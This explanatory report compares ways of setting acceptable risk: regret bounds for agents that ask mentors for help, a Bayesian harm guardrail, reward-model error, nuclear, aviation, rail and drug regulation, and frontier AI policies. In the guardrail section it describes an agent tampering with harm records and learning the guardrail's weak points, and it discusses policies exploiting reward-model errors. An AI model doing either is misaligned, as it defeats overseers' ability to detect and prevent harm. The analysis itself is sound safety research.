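Plaut, Zhu and Russell study how often an agent has to ask for help. At each step their agent sees an input, then acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. Let μₜ be the probability that an action avoids catastrophe at step t. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these probabilities, so they define regret as

Πₜ μₜ(mentor's action) − Πₜ μₜ(agent's action).

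Small risks accumulate over a long run, so they lower a product much more than an average. Plaut and colleagues therefore want total regret, not average regret, to approach zero as runs get longer. The agent knows the length of the run in advance and uses it to set its level of caution.

This regret bound can limit absolute harm if the mentor is safe enough. For example, if a mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9% and the agent's regret is at most 0.5 percentage points, the agent avoids it with probability at least 99.4%. The same bound gives no useful limit on harm if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI in applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

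The agent never observes μₜ, since people see only whether a catastrophe happened. It has to learn from the mentor's demonstrations, so it needs a way to apply what the mentor did in one situation to another. The proofs assume that when the agent faces an input x, copying what the mentor did for a similar input x′ adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually call for the same response.

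Even so, in the general case, worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of requests for help grows more slowly than T. In that worst case, the mentor is sure to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost sure to cause it.

The proof uses a world made of many small, unrelated problems. Suppose a run has a million steps, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent may ask for help 1,000 times. The range is split into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each. An answer about one section doesn't help with the others, so the agent must guess in at least 9,000 of them. With L = 1, each wrong action adds at most a 1-in-20,000 risk of disaster. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of finishing the run without a disaster is about 1 in 80,000.

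Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the agent knows a simple enough class of policies that includes the mentor's. The class is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which means that even an opponent who picks the inputs can force only a limited number of mistakes. A finite VC dimension, which limits how many patterns of answers the class can produce, is also enough if no group of inputs is too much more common than under a fixed reference distribution. This limit on the inputs resembles the factor of 50 between tests and use in the previous section, and has the same weakness against attackers.

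The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It also asks for help whenever an input is far from every earlier input where the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. The weighting limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the risk from each one. Together they make both total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero as T grows.

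### From avoiding catastrophe to earning a reward

The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also earn rewards and may enter states they cannot leave. Plaut and colleagues let the mentor and the agent start from the same state and follow their own paths, so an agent that enters a bad state it cannot leave has regret in every later round. They prove that regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the agent's regret in a version of the catastrophe problem that adds up the risks. If the catastrophe regret goes to zero, the reward regret grows more slowly than T. Unlike Kosoy's result, the theorem covers infinitely many states, but it guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as its mentor.

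The bounds on regret and on requests for help both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows the resulting bound on the share of steps at which the agent asks for help, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a request, over a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
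| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The same percentages apply to regret. In one dimension, a regret of 3% of the maximum is compatible with a 3% chance of opening the wrong door at the first step and staying behind it. With ten dimensions, the formula would allow a chance above 50%. Vanishing average regret is therefore reassuring only if the run is long enough to make the bound small.

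Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Besides the slow rates, it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut writes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs in image classification, but less so for agents. An initial set of recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of requests considerably, because the agent would not have to ask about every kind of situation.

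### A bound on the harm from each action

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) bound the probability of harm directly, rather than regret. Their guardrail checks each action just before an AI system takes it, and rejects the action if the bound is above a threshold C.

The guardrail keeps a list of theories about the world and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. Suppose three theories remain, and they make different predictions about a proposed action.

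| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 1% |
| C | 2% | 30% |

The probability-weighted average is a 0.77% chance of harm, which is far too low if theory C is true. Using the highest figure from any theory would be safe, but someone can nearly always invent a theory on which an action is disastrous. Bengio and colleagues instead look for a cautious theory that is still plausible.

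When the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the selected theory is the one with the largest product of its probability and the chance of harm under it. Here that is C, so the bound is 30%. After enough data, the true chance of harm is provably no higher than the selected theory's, but the proof does not show how much data is enough.

A second theorem covers data that change over time, including data that depend on the agent's actions. The theories are ranked from most to least probable, and each is kept if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm among the theories kept. With α at 5%, theories A and B are kept and the bound is 1%. Lowering α to 1% also keeps C, which raises the bound to 30%.

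If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a worst-case rule over an ambiguity set, with α playing the role of the radius. Choosing α requires a lower limit on the prior probability of a theory that nobody has identified. If the true theory is not among those considered, the guarantee fails.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated game. An agent chooses among ten actions, whose average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten bits. If a reward exceeds a set level, the game "explodes" and ends, so the high rewards the agent seeks also cause the harm. Each game lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail.

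With α near 0, the guardrail from the second theorem rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that uses the average over theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem's guarantee applies only when α is below about 0.001, because there are 1,024 possible strings, all equally likely at the start. The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the proven bound to the average in practice.

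At high values of α, the guardrail's estimate was at or above the true chance of harm more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a 50% chance of harm, the estimate was usually too low. A guardrail can therefore satisfy the theorem overall and still underestimate the risk of the actions that matter most.

Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the total risk over many actions. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a limit of C = 0.1, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

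The theorems also need data about harm, which sensors or people have to record. A theory that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when harm is recorded make the same predictions until the recording fails. An agent could exploit the difference by tampering with the records. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting the first act of tampering as a harm itself. The open problems they list include how to limit needless rejections, how to compute the probabilities for realistic theories, and how to stop an agent from learning the guardrail's weak points.

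### An accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy

Developers of language models usually have no bound of either kind. They do measure how well a reward model predicts people's preferences, but a low error does not guarantee low regret for the model trained on it. Lukas (2025) summarises proofs of this in *the perils of optimizing learned reward functions*.

Developers measure a reward model's average error on one set of responses, but training changes which responses the language model gives. Suppose a harmful style of answer makes up 0.01% of the reward model's data. If the reward model mistakenly gives this style the top score but scores everything else perfectly, its average error is at most 0.01% of the reward range. A language model trained to maximise the score will then use that style every time. Lukas's example is a dangerous answer with a cat emoji in place of every space.

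Lukas and co-authors call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a limit L, where 1 is the regret of the worst policy. If the data include every possible response, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe, but ε has to shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest response. If that probability is one in a billion and L is 0.1, the guarantee requires an average error below about 7 in 100 billion.

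For a fixed ε, there may be no safe data. If ε is 1% and there are 100 separate harmful styles, at least one must make up no more than 1% of the data, and collecting more balanced data only changes which style is rare.

In RLHF, developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Lukas reports that this penalty does not remove the problem if, for every prompt, the starting model gives a low enough probability to some bad response. This condition probably holds for language models because they have so many possible responses. The regret bounds of Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a limit on the total error for each prompt, which is much stronger than assuming a low average error.

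These worst-case results prove that a bad reward model with low error exists, but not that ordinary training will produce one. Lukas calls them weak evidence that current techniques are too immature for high-stakes use. They still mean that a developer cannot present a reward model's test accuracy as a regret bound without also showing that its errors stay small on the responses the trained model gives.

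### How far the theorems reach frontier models

The impossibility results are easier to apply to frontier models than the guarantees are. The two-door argument holds for any learner, including a neural network with a trillion parameters, and so does the theorem that rare requests for help are not enough in general. A developer who wants to prove that a frontier model will not cause a catastrophe must therefore rely on something besides its ability to learn, such as a safe mentor, a way to reverse mistakes or prior knowledge of where the traps are. The results do not show that such a model will cause a catastrophe.

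The guarantees depend on things that developers of frontier models do not have. Nobody has a list of theories that is known to include the true one and is small enough for exact Bayesian updating, or can name a simple class of policies that contains a careful expert's response to every request. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists changed inputs, hostile prompts, misspecified rewards and failed human oversight as reasons a model that does well in training can act unsafely elsewhere. A theorem that covers one of these may assume that the others do not happen.

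The scale of deployment is also a problem. A system that handles 100 million requests a day and asks for help with 1% of them needs a million human answers daily. These theorems describe a single agent that can learn from each answer before its next step, but many copies of a deployed model work at once, so thousands of them may make the same mistake before anyone can correct it.

Delegation is more practical for an agent with a short list of permanent actions, such as deleting records, transferring money or publishing files. A developer can require human approval for each of these, and an auditor can test whether the agent bypasses the requirement. The list must be complete, but the agent does not need a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Requiring approval for listed actions also does not prevent harm that builds up through ordinary steps that look reversible.

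## How do nuclear, aviation, railway and medicine regulators set acceptable risk?

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have had to choose between these kinds of target for decades. Most of them use more than one.

| Standard | What it limits | Closest form | Who shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear design-basis accidents | Damage in each accident on a list | Worst case | Plant operator |
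| US nuclear safety goals | Average yearly risk of death near a plant | Expected harm | Regulator's staff, mostly for reactors as a class |
| Aviation system safety | Probability of each dangerous failure | Expected harm, plus a worst-case rule | Aircraft manufacturer |
| Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" | Risk reduction left undone | Regret, under a fixed ceiling | Employer or plant operator |
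| French railway equivalence | Risk compared with an existing system | Regret against a fixed benchmark | Project promoter |
| Non-inferiority drug trials | Shortfall against an existing drug | Regret against a fixed benchmark | Drug company |
| Positive risk balance | Harm compared with human drivers | Regret against a fixed benchmark | Vehicle manufacturer |

### Preparing for a list of accidents

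In the 1950s nobody could calculate how likely a reactor accident was. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how regulators instead assumed that certain severe accidents would happen, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and asked whether the plant would still protect the public.

Nuclear regulators require plants to withstand a set of specified accidents, called design-basis accidents. The best known is a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. The operator must assume that outside power and one safety component also fail, and show that the metal around the fuel stays below 2,200°F (1,204°C). The regulator's engineers check the calculation, which doesn't require an estimate of how often pipes break. Engineers can test much of the physics in a laboratory.

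This is a worst-case limit, but it covers only the accidents on the list, and what goes on the list depends partly on judgements about probability. American rules on where to build reactors, for instance, refer to "credible" accidents, and the NRC's staff have sometimes interpreted that word as a numerical limit on probability.

Three Mile Island's designers had planned for a more violent accident, such as a broken main pipe, but that did not protect the plant from a smaller one in 1979. A valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation made it worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

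### Safety goals for American reactors

A 1975 study for the NRC gave regulators a method for estimating how often accident sequences occur, now called probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply by the probability that each safety system fails. If a leak occurs once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that sequence damages the core once in 100,000 reactor-years. Engineers then add the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the core to get the core-damage frequency.

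After Three Mile Island, the NRC's advisory committee of outside experts proposed the first full set of numerical goals. It based one goal on a comparison with coal. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed that a nuclear plant cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output.

The policy that the NRC adopted in 1986 kept the comparison only as a general aim. Its two numerical objectives limit the risk to an average person near a plant:

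- The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Later industry guidance converts these objectives into annual limits of about 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. Both limit expected harm, and the NRC chose to use mean estimates to judge whether plants meet them. The objectives don't consider how many people live nearby, so a plant beside a city and one beside a village can have the same score.

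The NRC's two objectives also leave out contaminated land and the displacement of people. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan forced more than 100,000 people to leave their homes. After the accident, the NRC considered a separate goal for economic damage, but decided only to improve its guidance on costs and benefits.

Estimating deaths requires a model of weather, evacuation and radiation doses, so the NRC looked for limits on events at the plant. It first tried limiting the probability of a "large release" of radioactive material to one in a million per reactor-year. Its staff spent years trying to define "large", but gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

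Regulators settled on two simpler measures. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large radioactive release before people nearby can evacuate should occur less than once in 100,000. A plant that meets the first limit also meets the second if its containment building fails in at most one in ten core-damage accidents. The separate limit on core damage prevents an operator from relying on a strong containment building to make up for a weak cooling system.

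In 1990 the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that the uncertainties were too large to use these numerical goals as licensing standards. Reactor operators must instead comply with detailed engineering rules, and NRC staff use the goals to judge whether those rules make reactors as a class safe enough.

The NRC applies these numbers more directly when an operator wants to change a plant. If the plant's core-damage frequency is above 1 in 10,000 per year, the NRC expects changes to lower it or leave it the same. To require an improvement beyond what it considers adequate protection, the NRC must show that the improvement would increase safety substantially and be worth its cost.

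### One in a billion, and no single failure

Aviation regulators use probability limits when they approve a design. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets stricter limits for failures with worse effects.

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
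| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Severe accidents were happening about once in a million flight hours, and regulators attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They concluded that all system failures together should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

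This is one way to stop many small risks from adding up to a large one, but it depends on the assumed 100 types of failure. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 50,000 hours. One type of failure at the limit has about a 5% chance of occurring in that fleet. A hundred such types would cause five accidents on average, and a thousand would cause 50.

Under a second rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its probability. Even a part that fails once in a trillion hours generally needs a backup if its failure would bring down the aircraft. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, such as for physically implausible failures.

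The second rule protects against mistakes in the calculation, which in turn helps reveal weak backups. Suppose two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both computers, such as the loss of a shared power supply, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times over the limit. Manufacturers therefore also have to look for shared causes.

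For this analysis, the manufacturer lists the ways each function could fail, classifies the effects, and traces the combinations of faults that could cause each failure. It must also justify its data and assumptions. FAA engineers, or people the FAA has authorised to act for it, then decide whether the design complies. The FAA considers a low calculated probability only partial evidence. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion does not make the design acceptable.

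### A limit on what has been left undone

British employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually call this keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. Suppose a safety measure costs c in money, time and trouble, and prevents expected harm worth b. The employer must adopt it unless

c > g · b,

where g is greater than 1, because the cost has to be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If g is 3, an operator must install a £2 million filter that prevents £1 million of expected harm, but not a £4 million one.

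A compliant operator may omit a safety measure only if it would cost more than g times the harm it would prevent. This resembles a limit on expected regret, with the safest practicable version of the same plant as the benchmark. If g were 1 and the measures did not affect each other, the rule would minimise the combined cost of precautions and expected accidents. With a higher g, the operator must spend more on safety.

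On its own, the duty would permit a very dangerous plant if every improvement were too expensive. Regulators therefore also set a maximum acceptable risk. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report by a UK government taskforce, describes three regions of risk. Risks in the highest region are unacceptable even if nobody can reduce them at a reasonable cost. Those in the middle are tolerable if they are ALARP. In the lowest, the duty still applies, but regulators do not press for further reductions.

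For radiation from normal operation, the legal limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year. The standard model assumes that each sievert adds 5 percentage points to the risk of fatal cancer, so 1 mSv adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000. The boundary of the lowest region is a risk of one in a million a year, which corresponds to 0.02 mSv. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses that dose as its objective.

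The operator must show in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that it complies. According to the draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the operator owns the safety case and is its main user. ONR's inspectors examine a sample of it, focusing on the greatest hazards and uncertainties. No one may run a nuclear installation without a licence from ONR.

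The taskforce found that the system had become too cautious. People in Britain receive an average of about 2.7 mSv a year, over 100 times the dose objective, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. British regulators lowered the dose objectives in 2006 because typical doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk from a given dose had hardly changed. Operators also tend to treat the newest plant's safety features as the minimum for the next one, so standards keep rising even when the risks have not increased.

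Minimax regret has a related weakness, since adding an option can make the others look worse. When Hitachi-GE submitted a reactor design that it considered ALARP, inspectors pointed to stricter practice at Sizewell B, an existing plant with a different design. One alternative they raised needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after a long and expensive delay. The cost test limits this problem, because an alternative that costs too much does not count against the operator, but someone still has to assess it.

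ALARP also omits most of the benefits of running the plant, although it includes the cost of precautions. According to the taskforce, one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. Inspectors cannot take this benefit into account when an individual decision risks delaying a reactor.

Britain and the United States are revising their versions of the duty. In the response to the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), ministers promised an expert panel on how much nuclear risk is tolerable. ONR (2026) has proposed replacing its objectives with levels below which inspectors should not seek further improvements. For people living near a site, the level would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year, which carries a risk of about five in a million. ONR planned to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

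The taskforce also wants to replace the gross disproportion test with a proportion test, which would bring g closer to 1. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes a court that had already called the existing test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the law.

The American proposal goes further. ABC News reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) that the NRC wants to drop its similar duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" while leaving the dose limits unchanged. Operators would instead have to take stronger precautions as doses approached the limits. A consultant who supports the change called the old duty a "moving target". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that the change could allow higher doses in some cases, though still within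 the limits. The NRC was still preparing the change in late August, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

### At least as safe as the old system

Other regulators compare a new system with one already in use. The French principle *globalement au moins équivalent* (GAME) requires a new or altered railway to be, overall, at least as safe as comparable existing ones. If R is the risk, the test is

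R(new) − R(reference) ≤ 0.

This caps regret at zero, except that the benchmark is an existing system rather than the best one available. The word "overall" allows trade-offs. For example, a driverless metro has no driver to notice a person on the track, but platform doors can prevent more deaths than a driver would. The promoter writes a safety file, independent assessors examine it, and the state authorises the line.

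European Union rules since 2013 give railways three ways to show that a hazard is acceptable: following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval, and have similar functions and operating conditions. For technical failures that could directly cause a catastrophic accident, the rules set a limit of one in a billion per operating hour, the same number as in aviation.

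Comparison helps because an engineer may not need to know either risk exactly. If a new signalling system differs from the old one in only two components, the assessors can concentrate on those two.

Drug regulators allow a new treatment to be slightly worse than an old one, because it may have fewer side effects or be easier to take. In a non-inferiority trial, a company gives some patients the new drug and others the standard one. The company chooses a margin before the trial and must then show that the top of the 95% confidence interval for

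failure rate (new) − failure rate (standard)

is below that margin. Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points and both drugs fail in 20% of patients. With 300 patients in each group, the interval extends to about 6.4 points, so the new drug passes. With 100 in each, it extends to about 11.1 points and the drug fails, although it did just as well. The company bears the burden of uncertainty, so it has a reason to run a larger trial.

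The margin must be smaller than the standard drug's benefit, or a useless drug could pass. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore starts with the benefit that earlier trials reliably established, and usually allows a new drug to lose only part of it, often half. This assumes that the standard drug still works as well as it did in those trials, which may be false for an antibiotic if bacteria have become resistant.

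Repeated comparisons can also lower standards. If each new drug may be two points worse than the last, the fifth may be ten points worse than the original. British nuclear standards have instead drifted upward, because the benchmark has been the newest plant. A regulator who wants to avoid drift in either direction has to set a fixed benchmark and decide when it is out of date.

In 2008, the American drug regulator used the same method to limit harm from new diabetes drugs. Before approval, a company had to rule out an 80% increase in heart attacks and similar events. If it could not rule out a 30% increase, it had to do so in a further trial after approval. The regulator thus accepted more uncertainty at first, when data were scarce, and required better evidence later.

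A German government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles is justified only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. This standard allows automated vehicles to kill some people whom human drivers would have avoided, as long as they save more people than they kill.

Comparisons between automated vehicles and human drivers depend on which drivers count. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a higher standard, a "careful and competent" driver. This is harder to measure, because crash statistics cover all drivers. European Union rules also suggest an absolute figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A comparison with human drivers can only be as protective as its benchmark, and road traffic kills more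 than a million people a year worldwide.

### How the estimates compare with experience

By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. A rate of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years would mean about 1.5 accidents in that time. Three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had destroyed five reactor cores.

Three or more accidents would happen by chance about 18% of the time at that rate, so the record does not clearly contradict it. The 1975 study's estimate was lower, about one in 20,000, which lowers the chance to about 4%. But the study covered American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. The choice between counting accidents and counting reactors matters even more, because five independent accidents would have less than a 2% chance even at the higher rate.

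The three meltdowns at Fukushima had a common cause. A tsunami about 14 metres high flooded a site that its operator had prepared for waves of about 6 metres, and disabled the backup power for several reactors at once. The operator's worst-case limit failed because the wave exceeded it. Any calculation that treated the reactors' failures as independent would also have been wrong.

The Boeing 737 MAX passed aviation certification despite a fatal flaw. Its MCAS software, which relied on one sensor at a time, pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counteract it within a few seconds, so it rated the failure as no worse than major in normal flight. In two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading activated the software repeatedly, and 346 people died. The faulty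 reading also set off several other alarms, which Boeing had not reproduced when it tested pilots' responses.

The severity rating of the 737 MAX's flight-control software mattered more than any error in a probability, because the one-in-a-billion limit and the ban on single failures apply only to catastrophic failures. A lower rating removed both protections. Boeing employees acting for the FAA had done much of the checking. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

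Congress changed the law in 2020, and the FAA's current guidance puts more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots must respond. The FAA still does not consider it feasible to quantify pilot error. A manufacturer may rely on a pilot's action in its safety assessment only if evidence shows that an ordinary crew could perform it.

### Where the numbers stop

Regulators have tended to use probability limits where they have failure data. Pumps, valves and sensors fail often enough that engineers can count the failures and combine the counts in a fault tree to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. When the NRC adopted its trial goals in 1983, it left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Deliberate misuse of an AI model raises the same problem.

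The FAA exempts some emergency equipment from its probability limits and requires specific design features instead, because evacuations can happen in too many ways to assign probabilities. For complex software, it relies heavily on disciplined development and testing, because methods for simpler equipment may miss errors in how systems interact. A manufacturer that has too little data on a new system to check a critical assumption must add safety margin or show that the conclusion holds even if the assumption is somewhat wrong.

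Stable designs make operating data useful. An airliner design stays in service for decades, and its manufacturer must reassess safety when it changes the design, so experience with one aircraft helps predict how the next will perform. Even then, a modest change can invalidate old assumptions, as the MCAS flight-control software did on the Boeing 737 MAX. AI developers replace their models within months, often without knowing which of the old model's failures the new one shares.

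Worst-case rules require less data but more engineering knowledge. An inspector can check that an aircraft has two independent hydraulic systems without knowing how often either fails, but must understand what each one does. ALARP requires a list of possible improvements with their costs and benefits, and an inspector who can tell whether the operator has overlooked an improvement.

Independent inspection matters whatever form the safety target takes, because the company that proposes an activity usually writes the analysis. A regulator that relies on an earlier review also relies on whoever did it. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactors use earlier safety authorisations of the same designs by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. This could save a lot of repeated work, but errors in the earlier review could carry over, and a demonstration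 reactor may run under different conditions from a commercial one.

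## What do frontier AI rules and company policies require, and compared with what?

Most of the main rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, name abilities that a model must not have unless its developer adds safeguards. None of the main rules sets a numerical limit on acceptable harm. Several also compare a model with a baseline, such as an older model or a competitor's, and the choice of baseline can decide whether the model passes.

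### From acceptable risk to testable abilities

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, while a capability threshold limits what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to check reliably. They therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. If risk estimates became more reliable, risk thresholds could guide these decisions more directly. They also think that regulators, rather than companies, have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds.

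Suppose a company decides that a model may raise the yearly probability of a mass-casualty biological attack by at most 1 in 10,000. It assumes that 50 people a year would seriously attempt one and that 10% of them would get past the model's safeguards. The model would then help five people a year, so it may raise each one's chance of success by at most 1 in 50,000. No experiment with volunteers could measure so small a change. The company instead sets the capability threshold at something an attacker would have to master before the danger became real, such as a difficult laboratory step.

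The threshold's reliability depends on the assumptions behind it. If half the attackers get past the safeguards instead of a tenth, the acceptable increase falls to 1 in 250,000, but the laboratory test stays the same. If the company publishes only the capability threshold, outsiders cannot tell how much risk it was willing to accept. American nuclear regulators also use core damage as a more measurable stand-in for deaths, but they published their limits on deaths first.

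### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from 2025, gives them one way to comply. The Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the chapter's drafting intended it for 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years.

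Companies must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They estimate the probability and severity of each, although a rating such as "moderate" is enough. They must then define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. A company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model.

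This is a real condition for release, but the company chooses the limit and only has to justify it. The company must also leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model, tests that missed some of its capabilities, and people who get round the safeguards. This margin plays the same role as the radius in robust optimisation, and its size is equally hard to defend because the code requires an "appropriate" margin without giving a size or formula. Usefully, the company must also report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

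The code also lets companies skip some checks, including independent external evaluation, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must pose no materially different danger and score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences. The reference must have completed a full assessment or been on the market before the code came out, and the company must know it in detail, which rules out most competitors' models. If the reference no longer counts as safe, the company has six months to find another or complete the checks it skipped.

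The code's security requirements come close to a worst-case limit. Companies must name the attackers they intend to keep out, including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Engineers can prepare for this attack without knowing how likely it is, as they do for a design-basis accident at a nuclear plant. But the requirements do not apply to a model if anyone can already download a more capable one, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

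### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. Large developers must publish a framework with their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, but not for choosing lax thresholds.

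Under one exclusion in the law, information that a model provides does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can get substantially the same information from a public source other than a large AI model. The benchmark therefore includes textbooks but not other companies' chatbots.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, went further and would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Courts often judge whether a risk is reasonable by weighing it against the burden of avoiding it, so the ban might have worked somewhat like Britain's duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to replace the ban with disclosure duties close to California's.

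### What three leading companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as the newest version on 2 December, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations start from capability thresholds. One is an AI's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another is its ability to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or to double the pace of AI progress.

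Anthropic says that once a model passes a threshold, its developer should make a strong argument that catastrophe remains unlikely. For weapons, this means showing that the model will not make users "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly". It specifies a baseline only for novel weapons, where it suggests comparing against a world with no AI models better than those of 2023.

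Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. One of the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that "expected harm from known misalignment is low", where misalignment means a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

Because Anthropic's standard weighs benefits, it is closer to a limit on loss than to a limit on harm alone. But a developer can meet it by showing that a release is better than withholding the model, even if there is a much safer way to release it. In the release example from earlier, suppose the severe state has a probability of 8%. Full release then has an expected loss of 8, against 10 for withholding the model, so its benefits exceed its risks, yet staged release would have an expected loss of only 4.9.

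OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets "critical capability levels" at which the company must show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

All three companies make some allowance for what other developers do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the London nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found such allowances in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that AI developers had published by October 2025.

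| Rule or policy | What it limits or requires | Closest form | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
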